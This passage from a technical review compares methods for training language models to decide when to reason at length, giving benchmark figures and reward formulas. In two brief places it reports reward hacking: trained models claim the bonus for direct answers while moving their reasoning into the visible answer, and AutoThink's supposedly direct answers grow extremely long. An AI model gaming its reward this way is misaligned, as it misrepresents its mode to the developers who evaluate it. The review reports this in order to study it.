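| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 48.6% → 51.7% | 10,633 → 5,108 | 27.5% → 34.6% |
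| DeepScaleR 1.5B | 56.7% → 55.7% | 5,817 → 4,893 | 42.3% → 41.9% |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | 64.4% → 64.8% | 7,815 → 4,635 | 52.7% → 54.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-Math 7B | 70.5% → 68.8% | 9,053 → 3,974 | 67.1% → 62.7% |

Only the two distilled models became more accurate. DeepScaleR and Skywork both lost accuracy. They had already been trained extensively with reinforcement learning, so they had less to gain from more of it. This fits the AdaptThink result for δ = 0, where the gains came from the training rather than from the option to skip thinking.

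Tu and colleagues show, mostly in graphs, that thinking becomes more frequent as problems get harder. On MATH500, their trained 1.5B model was 56.4% accurate when it thought, 90.1% when it did not, and 84.0% overall, so it must have thought on about 18% of the questions. The model used thinking for the harder problems, so the lower accuracy with thinking is not evidence that thinking hurt.

### Microsoft's contest between the modes

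AdaptThink and AutoThink used only mathematics problems with checkable answers for training. Microsoft researchers also trained on open-ended requests, using a method called Hybrid Group Policy Optimization. Jiang, Wu and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in *Native Hybrid Thinking Models* (2025), and an earlier version of the paper, *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025), gives the details.

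The researchers began with thinking mode fusion, which they call hybrid fine-tuning, on 1.7 million examples. The thinking examples were mathematics, programming and science questions, and the direct-answer examples were mostly simple requests from real chatbot conversations, so the model could start to associate each mode with a kind of question before reinforcement learning.

They then trained it on 76,000 mathematical and general requests. For each one, the model writes equal numbers of answers in both modes. A fixed rule scores answers that a program can check, and a learned model of human preferences scores the rest. The method turns these scores into two separate rewards:

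- Every answer in the better mode gets 1, and every answer in the other mode gets 0. Direct mode wins if its average score plus a margin δ exceeds the average for thinking. This reward affects only the opening tag, which sets the mode.
- The best answer within each mode gets 1, and the others get 0. This reward affects the whole answer, so the model improves in both modes while it learns to choose.

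The margin resembles AdaptThink's bonus, but the winning mode gets the full reward however narrowly it wins. In the main experiments, the margin, δ, was 0.2 and the model wrote four answers per request. If two came from each mode, a mode's average score on a mathematics problem could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the margin would only break ties, always in favour of direct mode.

With so few samples, chance decides many contests. On the earlier easy question (95% against 93%), direct mode would win 88% of the time. On the hard one (60% against 20%), thinking would win only 65% of the time. On a harder question that thinking solves in 30% of attempts and direct mode in 5%, direct mode would win 53% of the contests, mostly because both modes would score zero and the tie would go to direct mode. Training would then slightly favour the mode that almost always fails. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) describes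 a related problem in training where the model picks its own mode. If 13 of 15 thinking answers are correct and the only direct answer is also correct, direct mode appears perfect based on a single sample.

The Microsoft researchers introduced "hybrid accuracy", the share of questions on which a model chooses the right mode. To decide which mode is right for a question, they sample several answers in each and pick the mode that scores better, or the one with shorter answers if the scores are close. On MATH500, reinforcement learning raised hybrid accuracy from 41.4% to 54.4% for a 1.5B model and from 34.2% to 71.9% for a 7B model.

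Guessing would score about 50%, so the smaller model's result is weak. The larger model's 71.9% is harder to judge. Before reinforcement learning, it thought on most questions at every difficulty level and scored 34.2%, which suggests that thinking was the right label for only about a third of the questions. A model that never thinks might therefore score around 66%, not far below 71.9%. This comparison is rough because the labels depend on the model being tested, but the paper should have included such a baseline.

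The trained 7B model scored 93.8% on MATH500, about the same as after fine-tuning, and 66.7% on AIME 2024, up from 56.7%. It thought less on easier MATH500 levels. During training, the 7B model gradually thought less often on MATH500 while the 1.5B model thought more often, perhaps because the smaller model has more to gain from thinking. The paper has no table of tokens saved, so the method's efficiency is hard to compare with that of the other two.

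### The same methods on hard problems

In September 2025, Xu and colleagues compared their own method, which trains models with thinking switched off, with AdaptThink and AutoThink under the same conditions. All the models in the table started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. BeyondAIME is a set of harder contest problems, and Laser rewards shorter reasoning without offering a choice of mode.

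| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | GPQA-Diamond | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, thinking | 29.6% | 23.0% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 14,300 |
| Untouched, direct | 12.4% | 10.9% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 3,600 |
| AdaptThink | 28.1% | 22.6% | 10.0% | 14.8% | 6,500 |
| AutoThink | 30.3% | 25.2% | 9.4% | 17.4% | 8,700 |
| Laser | 30.3% | 24.9% | 9.7% | 21.1% | 6,900 |

AdaptThink used 55% fewer tokens than the original model, and AutoThink used 39% fewer. Each AIME score is based on 960 answers, so the standard error of a difference in accuracy is about two points, and none of the four differences is much larger than that. The GPQA scores are a poor measure of scientific ability, because nearly all of them are far below the 25% expected from guessing. The models probably often failed to give an answer that the grader could read.

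In the re-test, AutoThink and AdaptThink still used fewer tokens, but their original accuracy gains did not hold up. AutoThink improved accuracy on AIME 2024 by 7.1 points in the original paper and by 0.7 in the re-test. AdaptThink went from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 1.5. Laser, which uses a length reward, did about as well as both, so training a model to choose between modes has no clear advantage over a well-designed length reward on hard problems.

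AdaptThink can save tokens by shortening thinking as well as by skipping it. In a second re-test, Xu, Xie and colleagues applied it to hybrids they had built from Qwen2.5. Their 7B model scored 65.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 65.6% for a baseline that always thinks, and its average output fell from 29,936 tokens to 18,123. It skipped thinking on only 12% of the problems. If it had thought at the usual length on the rest, the average would have been about 27,600 tokens, so shorter thinking accounts for roughly four fifths of the saving. By the same calculation, about three quarters of the original AdaptThink 1.5B model's saving on AIME came from skipped thinking.

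AdaptThink does not explicitly reward shorter thinking, but the token limit during training implicitly penalizes length, because reasoning cut off by the limit receives no reward.

Some models save nothing on the hardest problems because they think on every one. *Adaptive Deep Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varies the rewards with difficulty. When a model's short answers to a question are accurate enough, a correct short answer earns 1.5 and a correct long one earns 1. Below that threshold, a correct long answer earns 1.5 and a correct short one earns 1. The paper's best 7B model, trained at Tencent, thought on 39% of MATH500, 81% of the harder OlympiadBench, 76% of a set of 100 past AIME problems, and every problem from AIME 2024 and 2025. Compared with a model that always thinks, it used 32% fewer tokens on MATH500 and scored two points lower. On AIME 2024, it used slightly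 more tokens and scored 63.3% instead of 56.7%, a difference of two problems, apparently from one attempt at each.

### Thinking by choice and thinking on demand

Most of these scores come from models that chose their own mode, so they reflect both how well the model chooses and how well it performs in each mode. A model whose AIME score falls may have skipped thinking on the wrong problems, or its thinking may have become worse. A score may also stay stable while thinking gets worse, if direct answers improve enough to compensate. Separating these effects requires running the trained model with thinking forced on for every question.

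The main AdaptThink results do not include such a test, and neither does the re-test of September 2025. Tu and colleagues come closest. They ran their trained 1.5B model with three prompts:

| Prompt | Average accuracy, five tests | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsis (own choice) | 51.7% | 5,108 | 34.6% | 9,514 |
| Standard thinking prompt | 52.1% | 5,408 | 35.0% | 9,862 |
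| Forced direct | 50.9% | 4,722 | 32.7% | 8,668 |

The untrained model had scored 48.6% with the standard prompt, so there is no sign that learning to skip thinking damaged the thinking mode. But the standard prompt only opens the think block, and a model trained to close it early may still do so with this prompt. The small increase in tokens suggests that this happened often. A stricter test would prevent the model from closing the block at once. AdaptThink does this in its practice answers by starting them with a word such as "Alright".

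The bottom row is more surprising. Before training, a prompt to skip thinking gave 37.5% accuracy with 2,528 tokens. After training, forced direct answers were nearly as long and as accurate as the others, averaging over 8,000 tokens on AIME. Much of the reasoning had evidently moved into the visible answer. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this leakage is a form of reward hacking, since a model can receive the bonus for direct answers and still reason after the think block. When this happens, the model's choice of mode matters much less than its thinking rate suggests.

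Wang and colleagues at Tencent tested their fine-tuned hybrid model before reinforcement learning. It scored 57.1% when told to reason at length and 58.0% when left to choose, and it chose to think on 93% of the questions. A model trained only on long reasoning also scored 58.0%. The researchers did not repeat the comparison after reinforcement learning had taught the model when to think, although a drop in score would be more likely then.

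### Larger models and subjects beyond mathematics

By late 2026, researchers had tried mode selection on stronger hybrids. In October, Kim, Lee and colleagues introduced a method that trains only the choice of mode (*Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, 2026). In their version of the template, the first token after the opening think tag decides whether the model thinks. They first fine-tuned each model on its own correct answers in both modes, then used reinforcement learning on about 1,000 questions to adjust the probability of that token. They estimate that this takes about 2% of AdaptThink's training computation.

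To judge the choices, one can compare the model with a coin that thinks equally often. If the model thinks on a share q of the questions, chosen at random, its expected accuracy is

$$q\,a_T + (1-q)\,a_D$$

where a<sub>T</sub> and a<sub>D</sub> are now its average accuracies on the whole test. The last column applies this formula to Qwen3-8B, using the original model's accuracy in each mode.

| Test | Always thinking | Always direct | Own choice | Thinking share | Random choice |
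|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 96.6% | 84.1% | 90.5% | 25.0% | 87.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 25.4% | 52.9% | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 64.8% | 20.8% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 44.2% |

On MATH500 the model did three points better than chance. On AIME it did no better than chance, and skipping thinking on almost half of the problems lowered its score by more than 20 points on each year's exam. The comparison assumes that fine-tuning didn't change the accuracy of either mode. If fine-tuning lowered that accuracy, the model's choices were better than they appear.

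The reward design may be part of the problem. The method compares a question's thinking answers with thinking answers to other questions, and its direct answers with other direct answers. Suppose thinking solves a question 40% of the time and direct mode never does. If the batch averages are 80% for thinking and 50% for direct mode, with standard deviations of 20 and 40 points, the question is 2 deviations below average for thinking but only 1.25 below for direct mode. Training then favours direct mode on this question, even though it always fails there. Kim and colleagues also included a small bonus for direct answers, but it has no effect because it multiplies all direct rewards by the same number, which cancels out when those rewards are divided by their standard deviation.

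The results outside mathematics were also mixed. On recent LiveCodeBench tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 49.5% when it always thought and 35.4% when it chose whether to think. On GPQA-Diamond, its score fell from 58.8% to 55.4%. Qwen3-32B still chose to think on 87% of the programming tasks and 98% of the science questions. Its average accuracy over the two tests fell from 62.7% to 59.7%, and it used 17% fewer tokens. Kim and colleagues had used only mathematics problems to train the models to make this choice, which may explain why the skill transferred poorly.

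Earlier methods sometimes transferred better. On MMLU, AdaptThink's 7B model skipped thinking on 16% of the questions, wrote 32% less and kept its accuracy. Microsoft's 7B model improved from 34.7% to 38.8% on LiveCodeBench although its reinforcement learning included no programming tasks, but it also thought more often on such tasks.

Training on the target task may work better than relying on transfer. *Ada-RS* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on calls to software tools. Fine-tuning on examples made the model think on about half the requests, and training on pairs of better and worse answers left it thinking on every one. Choosing training answers with a reward for both accuracy and efficiency made the model think much less often and kept its tool calls accurate.

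## Why the choice collapses into one mode, and how training prevents it

A model that is learning when to think can start answering every question directly, or thinking about every question, within a few hundred training steps and sometimes fewer than 50. Researchers call this mode collapse. Reinforcement learning tends to cause it because when one mode earns slightly more reward on average, the model chooses it more and more often. The usual training formula makes this worse by giving very little weight to the one token that sets the mode. Several methods now keep both modes in use, but the model still doesn't always choose the right one for the question.

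### How a small advantage takes over

*Learning When to Think: Adaptive Reasoning for Test-Time Compute Allocation* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) describes a feedback loop. If one mode earns slightly more reward, the model samples it more often, training reinforces it more often, and the other modes disappear.

A simplified model shows where this leads. Suppose the model thinks with probability p, the same for every question, and let z = ln(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds of thinking. If thinking earns R<sub>T</sub> on average and a direct answer earns R<sub>D</sub>, the expected reward is pR<sub>T</sub> + (1 − p)R<sub>D</sub>. Training moves z in the direction that raises this reward, at the rate

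$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)(R_T - R_D)$$

where t is training time in suitable units. The direction depends only on which mode earns more, so even a tiny difference eventually moves p all the way to 0 or 1. At both ends p(1 − p) is zero and learning stops.

A lopsided policy is also slow to recover. With a reward difference of 1, going from 50% thinking to 90% takes about 13 units of time, and reaching 99% takes about 108. If the difference then changed sign, returning to 50% from 99% would take about eight times as long as returning from 90%. At 99% thinking, only 8% of groups of eight answers contain a direct answer, and the other groups can't be used to compare the modes. Training can widen the gap further, because the more frequent mode gets more of it and its answers may improve faster.

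Something similar happens when a question has several correct answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on such questions with rewards that treated all correct answers alike. The variety of solutions fell in 14 of 15 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the number of Python problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22. According to the paper's analysis, as the chance of one kind of solution appearing approaches zero, so does its expected effect on the weights.

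Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, a small difference in reward can have the same effect as a large one. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct, and the four direct ones receive a reward of 1.00 while the four thinking ones receive 0.99. The rescaled advantages are about +1 and −1, the same as if every thinking answer had been wrong. Kassenaar and colleagues therefore subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation.

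A model keeps using both modes only if its choice depends on the question. With AdaptThink's bonus, a direct answer earned 0.03 more than thinking on the easy question in the previous section, and thinking earned 0.35 more on the hard one. If one question in five is hard, thinking earns 0.046 more on average, and a model with a single p for all questions ends up always thinking. If one in twenty is hard, direct answers earn 0.011 more on average and the model never thinks. But a model that can tell the two kinds apart has a separate p for each, and the same equation takes p to 0 on easy questions and to 1 on hard ones. A good final policy therefore almost always chooses the same mode for a given question, but uses both modes across the full set of questions. The model has to learn to distinguish easy questions from hard ones before the average difference in reward eliminates one mode.

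### One token against thousands

One token at the start of the answer sets the mode. GRPO in its original form averages the loss over the tokens of each answer, so this token gets 1% of the weight in a direct answer of 100 tokens and 0.01% in a thinking answer of 10,000 tokens. The training signal about the mode is therefore weak in both cases, and 100 times weaker in the thinking answer.

This inequality makes thinking easier to lose than to recover. A model that almost always uses one mode learns about the choice mostly from its rare answers in the other. Mode tokens have less weight in thinking answers than in direct ones, so with these lengths, a model that almost always answers directly recovers 100 times more slowly than one that thinks equally often.

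Unequal weights can push the model towards the less accurate mode if correct answers are shorter than wrong ones, as Kassenaar and colleagues note they usually are. Suppose a group has four answers in each mode, and thinking mode gets three right while direct mode gets two.

- The mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625, so a correct answer lies 0.375 above it and a wrong one 0.625 below.
- The thinking answers all have 10,000 tokens. Their push towards thinking is (3 × 0.375 − 0.625) / 10,000 = 0.00005.
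- The correct direct answers have 100 tokens and the wrong ones 400. Their push towards direct mode is 2 × 0.375 / 100 − 2 × 0.625 / 400 = 0.0044.

The update favours direct mode by a wide margin, although thinking was more accurate. If all four direct answers had the same length, they would correctly push the model towards thinking.

Some newer versions of GRPO average over all the tokens in a group or batch, which gives every mode token the same weight. That removes the inequality, but the mode token is still one among thousands. Xu, Xie and colleagues found that without extra weight on this token, the proportions of the two modes hardly changed during training. Multiplying its weight by ten made the choice stable. With still larger weights, the model moved questions to thinking mode too early, including some it could have learned to answer directly.

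### Thinkless gives the mode token its own weight

*Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, May 2025) presented one of the first remedies. Its model begins each response with one of two special tokens, one for a short answer and the other for thinking.

The researchers first trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to respond in the mode set by these tokens. They paired each training question with a long response from DeepSeek-R1 and a short one from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, so that the model would start out about equally likely to use either mode. Across the three datasets they tried for this warm-up, thinking-mode accuracy on MATH500 fell from 86.1% to between 82.8% and 83.6%, and direct mode scored about 72%.

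In the reinforcement learning that followed, a correct direct answer earns 1, a correct thinking answer earns 1 − γ, and a wrong answer earns −1. If a<sub>T</sub> and a<sub>D</sub> are the accuracies of the two modes on a question, thinking earns (2 − γ)a<sub>T</sub> − 1 on average and a direct answer earns 2a<sub>D</sub> − 1. Direct mode therefore wins when

$$a_D > \left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{2}\right)a_T$$

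The main change is to the training objective. Let L<sub>i,0</sub> be the contribution of the mode token in answer i, and L<sub>i,t</sub> that of each of the T<sub>i</sub> tokens after it. Ordinary GRPO divides all of these by T<sub>i</sub> + 1. Thinkless uses

$$\alpha\,L_{i,0} + \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} L_{i,t}$$

with α = 0.001, whatever the length of the answer. Fang, Ma and Wang call this decoupled GRPO. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the mode token's weight is about the same as before. After the warm-up, direct answers to MATH500 averaged about 1,000 tokens and thinking ones more than 6,000, so on problems like these the change mainly makes the mode token count about six times as much in thinking answers.

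With ordinary GRPO, the model collapsed into direct mode. Within 120 training steps, fewer than ten of the 1,024 answers sampled at each step used thinking. With the decoupled objective, the model at first used thinking more often because it was more accurate, then gradually returned to direct answers as those improved. Thinking answers became less accurate late in training, which Fang, Ma and Wang attribute to the model reserving thinking for harder questions.

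In another test, with α = 0.5, the model settled on modes much faster and stopped answering some questions directly before training could improve those answers. This test and the one with ordinary GRPO show how the choice develops, but the paper does not give final accuracies for either.

The table compares the finished model with the original one.

| Test | Original, always thinking | Thinkless | Average tokens | Share answered with thinking |
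|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.0% | 27.3% | 18,063 → 7,099 | 100% |
| MATH500 | 86.1% | 81.8% | 5,675 → 2,555 | 52% |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8% | 94.6% | 3,029 → 1,144 | 26% |
| GSM8K | 83.5% | 84.2% | 1,919 → 624 | 13% |

Thinkless cuts token use by more than half on every test. On AIME, it uses extended thinking for every problem, so the whole reduction comes from shorter thinking. On MATH500, its score drops by more than four points.

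Fang, Ma and Wang compared their model, Thinkless, with a router that picked a reasoning model or a standard model at random. The router scored 76.1% on MATH500, well below Thinkless, while thinking on 48% of the problems. That baseline looks too weak. Judging by the two models' own results, a router that randomly sent 52% of the problems to the original reasoning model and the rest to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct should score about 81.2%, only 0.6 points below Thinkless. Compared with the same kind of router, Thinkless scores 1.7 points higher on Minerva Algebra but 1.2 points lower on GSM8K. Its advantage on these tests is that it uses fewer tokens than such a router on MATH500 and needs only one model.

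Xu, Xie and colleagues later retrained Thinkless on their own 7-billion-weight hybrid. Across MATH500 and two years of AIME, it scored half a point less than a model that always thinks and used 42% fewer tokens. Their own method scored 3.6 points more than always thinking, with a similar reduction in tokens. It gives the mode token ten times the usual weight and reduces the disadvantage of long answers. It also adds the bonus for correct direct answers after GRPO calculates the advantages, so the bonus cannot turn a correct thinking answer's advantage negative.

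### AdaThinking-E rewards uncertainty, then certainty

The same collapse occurs in models that read images. Researchers at the Chinese company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a model to answer questions about documents and charts. With ordinary GRPO, it soon answered all of them directly. *AdaThinking-E* removes the mode token from the usual objective and gives it a reward based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

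$$H = -\sum_m p_m \log_2 p_m$$

Here p<sub>m</sub> is the probability of mode m. H is 1 when the two modes are equally likely and 0 when the model is certain. The reward for the mode token is

$$w_m\left[(1-\alpha_k)H + \alpha_k(1-H)\right]$$

plus a term that encourages the model to start with one of the two mode tokens. The coefficient α<sub>k</sub> rises smoothly from about 0.02 at the start of training to nearly 1 at the end, and passes one half after 40% of the steps. Early on, an even split earns 0.98 before weighting and a 90–10 split earns 0.47. At the end, the even split earns almost nothing and the 90–10 split earns 0.53.

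Entropy is the same whether the model is certain of the right mode or the wrong one. Only the weight w<sub>m</sub> distinguishes the two cases. It compares the accuracy of the two modes in the group, with adjustments for when the accuracies are close or one mode has too few samples.

The researchers tested the schedule by holding the reward at one extreme throughout training. ChartQA consists mostly of easy questions about charts, and OCR-Reasoning is much harder.

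| Training | ChartQA: accuracy | ChartQA: thinking share | OCR-Reasoning: accuracy | OCR-Reasoning: thinking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 87.6% | 9.2% | 21.6% | 10.4% |
| Always rewarding uncertainty | 88.1% | 75.6% | 23.7% | 48.4% |
| Always rewarding certainty | 87.8% | 0.0% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| Uncertainty first, then certainty | 89.1% | 24.3% | 26.5% | 61.9% |

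Rewarding certainty from the start made the model collapse completely into direct mode. Rewarding uncertainty throughout kept both modes in use, but the model used extended thinking more often on easy questions than on hard ones. Only the full schedule produced sensible proportions of the two modes.

The paper also tests the trained model with each mode forced on, which many others don't do. On OCR-Reasoning, the model scored 26.1% when it always thought, 21.7% when it never did and 26.5% when it chose. Letting it choose therefore did not reduce accuracy, but it saved only 88 tokens per answer.

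### Switch-Reasoner controls the batch and compares each question

Fang, Fu and colleagues (2026) say in *Switch-Reasoner* that training on a mixture of tasks makes collapse more likely. If thinking happens to bring higher rewards for a while, the model may start thinking about everything, while a strong penalty on thinking can make it answer everything directly. They trained two Qwen3 models that accept images, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on 11 tasks ranging from geometry to recognising emotions in pictures. Each model either answers at once or calls an imaginary "thinking tool", which prompts it to reason first.

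The method uses a controller that monitors each batch of answers. If one mode is at least two percentage points more accurate but accounts for less than a fifth of the answers, the controller reduces the other mode's rewards in the next batch. It also intervenes when either mode accounts for more than 98% of the answers, whatever the accuracies.

The second level compares the modes on each question by making the model answer four times in each mode. If thinking succeeds at least two more times than direct mode, the model earns a small reward for choosing to think. If direct mode succeeds at least three times and thinking succeeds less often, the model earns the reward for choosing to answer directly. Otherwise, the reward favors neither mode.

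These rules favor direct answers when the modes are equally good. If both modes are right 90% of the time, chance alone produces a preference for direct mode on 24% of comparisons and for thinking on fewer than 4%. This bias probably helps reduce unnecessary thinking, although the method doesn't explicitly reward saving tokens.

| Training | 4B: average score | 4B: mathematics | 4B: thinking share | 8B: average score | 8B: mathematics | 8B: thinking share |
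|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always thinking | 70.7 | 71.9 | 100% | 71.9 | 73.6 | 100% |
| Always direct | 65.0 | 43.4 | 0% | 65.8 | 48.2 | 0% |
| Batch controller only | 70.8 | 66.8 | 86% | 72.0 | 68.4 | 30% |
| Full method | 71.6 | 67.2 | 52% | 72.2 | 68.8 | 38% |

The controller alone preserved both modes but did not set how often the models used each one. One model used extended thinking on 86% of questions and the other on 30%.

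The full method matched the average score of always thinking while thinking far less. It scored nearly five points lower on mathematics, where thinking helps most, but made up the difference on general image tasks. Its gain over the controller alone is doubtful. When Fang, Fu and colleagues used eight forced answers per mode instead of four, which should make the comparisons more reliable, the smaller model's average fell by 1.2 points. Differences of that size may be due to variation between training runs.

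### Three modes with a limit on length

Kassenaar and colleagues, at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to choose between short and long reasoning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. In every configuration, the model settled on one mode within 30 to 50 training steps. It always chose long reasoning when there was no bonus for short reasoning, and always chose short reasoning when the bonus was too large. A stronger penalty on the dominant mode did not prevent the collapse.

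One explanation for the collapse is that no question in the task needed the long mode, so the model had no basis for choosing between modes. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and more reasoning did not help the model solve the puzzles it failed. The labels also no longer distinguished answers by length, since "short" and "long" answers both averaged about 1,000 tokens.

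Two-mode training can also produce responses that don't match their mode labels. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) reports that AutoThink was already reward hacking after its first stage, when its supposedly direct answers to AIME problems were extremely long. The paper warns that this can make the whole training process collapse.

The August 2026 method switches to competition mathematics, where difficulty varies more, and offers three modes called NoThink, Short and Long. It combines several measures:

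1. For the first 45 steps, six of the eight answers to each question are forced, two in each mode. The model chooses freely in the other two.
2. A NoThink answer counts as wrong if it needs more than 1,024 tokens, and a Short answer if it needs more than 3,000. The model can no longer label an answer as brief and then reason at length.
3. Correct brief answers earn a bonus that shrinks as they grow longer. NoThink pays best up to about 800 tokens, Short up to 3,000 and Long beyond that.
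4. A balance penalty changes the advantage by 1/3 − f, where f is the share of free answers in that mode. It raises the advantage only for correct answers and lowers it only for wrong ones, so it never rewards a mistake. Wrong Long answers are exempt, to avoid driving the model away from long reasoning on hard problems.

After 90 steps, the model used NoThink for 20% of its practice answers, Short for 32% and Long for 47%. It chose Long more often at higher MATH500 difficulty levels, although it had never seen the difficulty labels. The table shows averages over three training runs, including a version trained only in Long mode.

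| Test | Untrained | Long only | Own choice | Average tokens: untrained → own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.1% | 83.7% | 78.1% | 1,930 → 459 |
| MATH500 | 79.6% | 80.2% | 78.2% | 4,743 → 2,810 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.5% | 29.7% | 27.6% | 12,266 → 10,716 (both years) |
| AIME 2025 | 23.1% | 23.0% | 22.2% | as above |

The method uses 41% fewer tokens on MATH500 with a small loss of accuracy. On GSM8K, it uses 76% fewer tokens, but accuracy falls by five points.

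The experiment provides little evidence about whether the three modes would last without the balance penalty. Kassenaar and colleagues tested this by phasing out the penalty between steps 60 and 85, but training ended at step 90. The model therefore trained for only five steps without any penalty, while the earlier collapse on Countdown took at least 30.

### Whether balanced modes lead to good choices

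Keeping both modes in use allows training to compare them, which is also the purpose of AdaptThink's forced sampling and AutoThink's first stage. But balancing the modes isn't enough to teach the model which questions need thinking. The model has to learn that from differences in accuracy between the modes, and there were none on Countdown.

As before, the table compares each model's choices with random choices that have the same thinking share. It covers AdaThinking-E and two smaller models that Kim and colleagues trained with forced half-and-half sampling. Exaone4-1.2B is a hybrid from the South Korean company LG.

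| Model and test | Thinking share | Own choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaThinking-E, ChartQA | 24.3% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| AdaThinking-E, OCR-Reasoning | 61.9% | 26.5% | 24.4% |
| Exaone4-1.2B, MATH500 | 25.5% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| Exaone4-1.2B, AIME 2024 | 21.9% | 33.8% | 28.9% |
| Exaone4-1.2B, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 27.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH500 | 31.8% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2024 | 93.8% | 43.8% | 43.5% |
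| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 96.3% | 31.7% | 37.1% |

With the same training method, Exaone's choices between modes were four to five points better than chance on every test, while Qwen3-1.7B's were hardly better than chance on any. Balanced sampling kept both modes available to both models, but only Exaone learned to use them well. The random scores for Kim and colleagues' models are again based on each mode's accuracy before training, which probably explains the last row. Qwen3-1.7B thought about 96% of the AIME 2025 problems and still scored 6.4 points lower than it had before training when it thought about every problem. Not thinking about the other 4% could have lowered its score by at most four points, so its thinking may have become less accurate.

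The three-mode model scores about three points higher on MATH500 than a random mixture of its Short-only and Long-only versions that uses the same number of tokens, but no higher on AIME. Kim and colleagues' Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern. A test with both easy and hard problems, such as MATH500, gives a model more chances to save tokens without losing accuracy, and the easy problems may be easier to tell from the hard ones. On AIME, the model has to predict which of several hard-looking problems it could solve without thinking. Kim and colleagues found that the probability Qwen3-1.7B gives to direct mode is only weakly related to whether its answer is correct.

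## Training with thinking switched off and testing with it on

A developer can avoid teaching a model to choose between modes by using thinking-off training, in which every practice answer is in direct mode. In the best-documented experiments, models trained this way reasoned as well as before, or slightly better, when researchers switched thinking back on. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tight token limit, which kept cutting the reasoning off, did far more damage. However, the direct answers in these experiments contained a lot of reasoning and grew longer during training, so the results do not show what happens to a model whose practice answers contain no reasoning.

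### How the method works

Xu and colleagues ran the main experiment in September 2025. They call their method Thinking-Free Policy Initialization, or TFPI. It starts from a model that already reasons at length and changes one thing about reinforcement learning, which is that every training question comes with an empty think block. If x is a question in the normal thinking template and x′ is the same question with the empty block, the training objective becomes

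$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{TFPI}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{J}(\theta, x')\right]$$

where D is the set of training questions and J is the objective of any RLVR method. The reward stays the same, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no bonus for brevity. The prompt still tells the model to reason step by step.

For J, Xu and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that weights every token in a group of answers equally and skips questions whose eight sampled answers are all correct or all wrong. The training set, Polaris-53K, has about 53,000 mathematics problems.

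The cap on answer length rises in three stages, from 4K to 8K to 16K tokens for Qwen3-4B and from 2K to 4K to 8K for DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B and 7B models. A low cap reduces the compute needed for the early steps and loses few useful questions. With a 4K cap, Qwen3-4B got some but not all of its eight direct answers right on 28,000 of the problems, and an 8K cap raised that number only to 29,000.

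After training, the researchers removed the empty block and tested the models in thinking mode, with up to 32K tokens per answer, or 48K for Qwen3-4B. The method's name includes "initialization" because they planned to follow this stage with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model thinks before every answer.

### Cutting reasoning short and leaving it out

The most informative comparison uses Qwen3-4B with a 4K cap. Ordinary reinforcement learning under this cap reduced the model's thinking-mode score on AIME 2025 by more than 40%. Thinking-off training under the same cap raised the score by about 2% and made the thinking-mode responses about 20% shorter. (The caption of the graph names AIME 2024, but the text and the starting score of 68.2% point to AIME 2025.)

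A cap can do this much damage because an answer that is cut off gets no reward. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's model, notes that this happens even when the reasoning so far is valid. Suppose all eight answers to a question would eventually be correct, but only two finish within the cap. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.46, so each short answer gets an advantage of +1.62 and each long one gets −0.54. Training then makes every token of the long answers less likely, including the checks and second attempts that would have led to the right result. *PAEC* (2026) describes this as an implicit selection pressure against very long responses.

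A 4K training cap is very tight for Qwen3-4B, although the training problems are easier on average than AIME problems. The untrained model thinks for about 22,000 tokens on an average AIME 2025 problem. When Xu and colleagues tested it with a 16K limit, 56% of its answers were cut off and its score fell to 42.6%.

The next table shows thinking-mode scores after 100 steps under the 4K cap, from a longer run of the same comparison. The last column gives the relative loss from ordinary training.

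| Test | Thinking tokens before training | Score before | Thinking-off training | Ordinary training | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 10,700 | 56.8% | 57.9% | 51.4% | 10% |
| AIME 2024 | 18,000 | 73.6% | 75.2% | 49.2% | 33% |
| AIME 2025 | 22,300 | 68.3% | 67.8% | 36.0% | 47% |
| BeyondAIME | 23,500 | 43.4% | 42.4% | 22.6% | 48% |

Ordinary training lowered scores most on the tests where the model had reasoned longest, as one would expect if it had learned to stop reasoning too early. The score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, barely changed.

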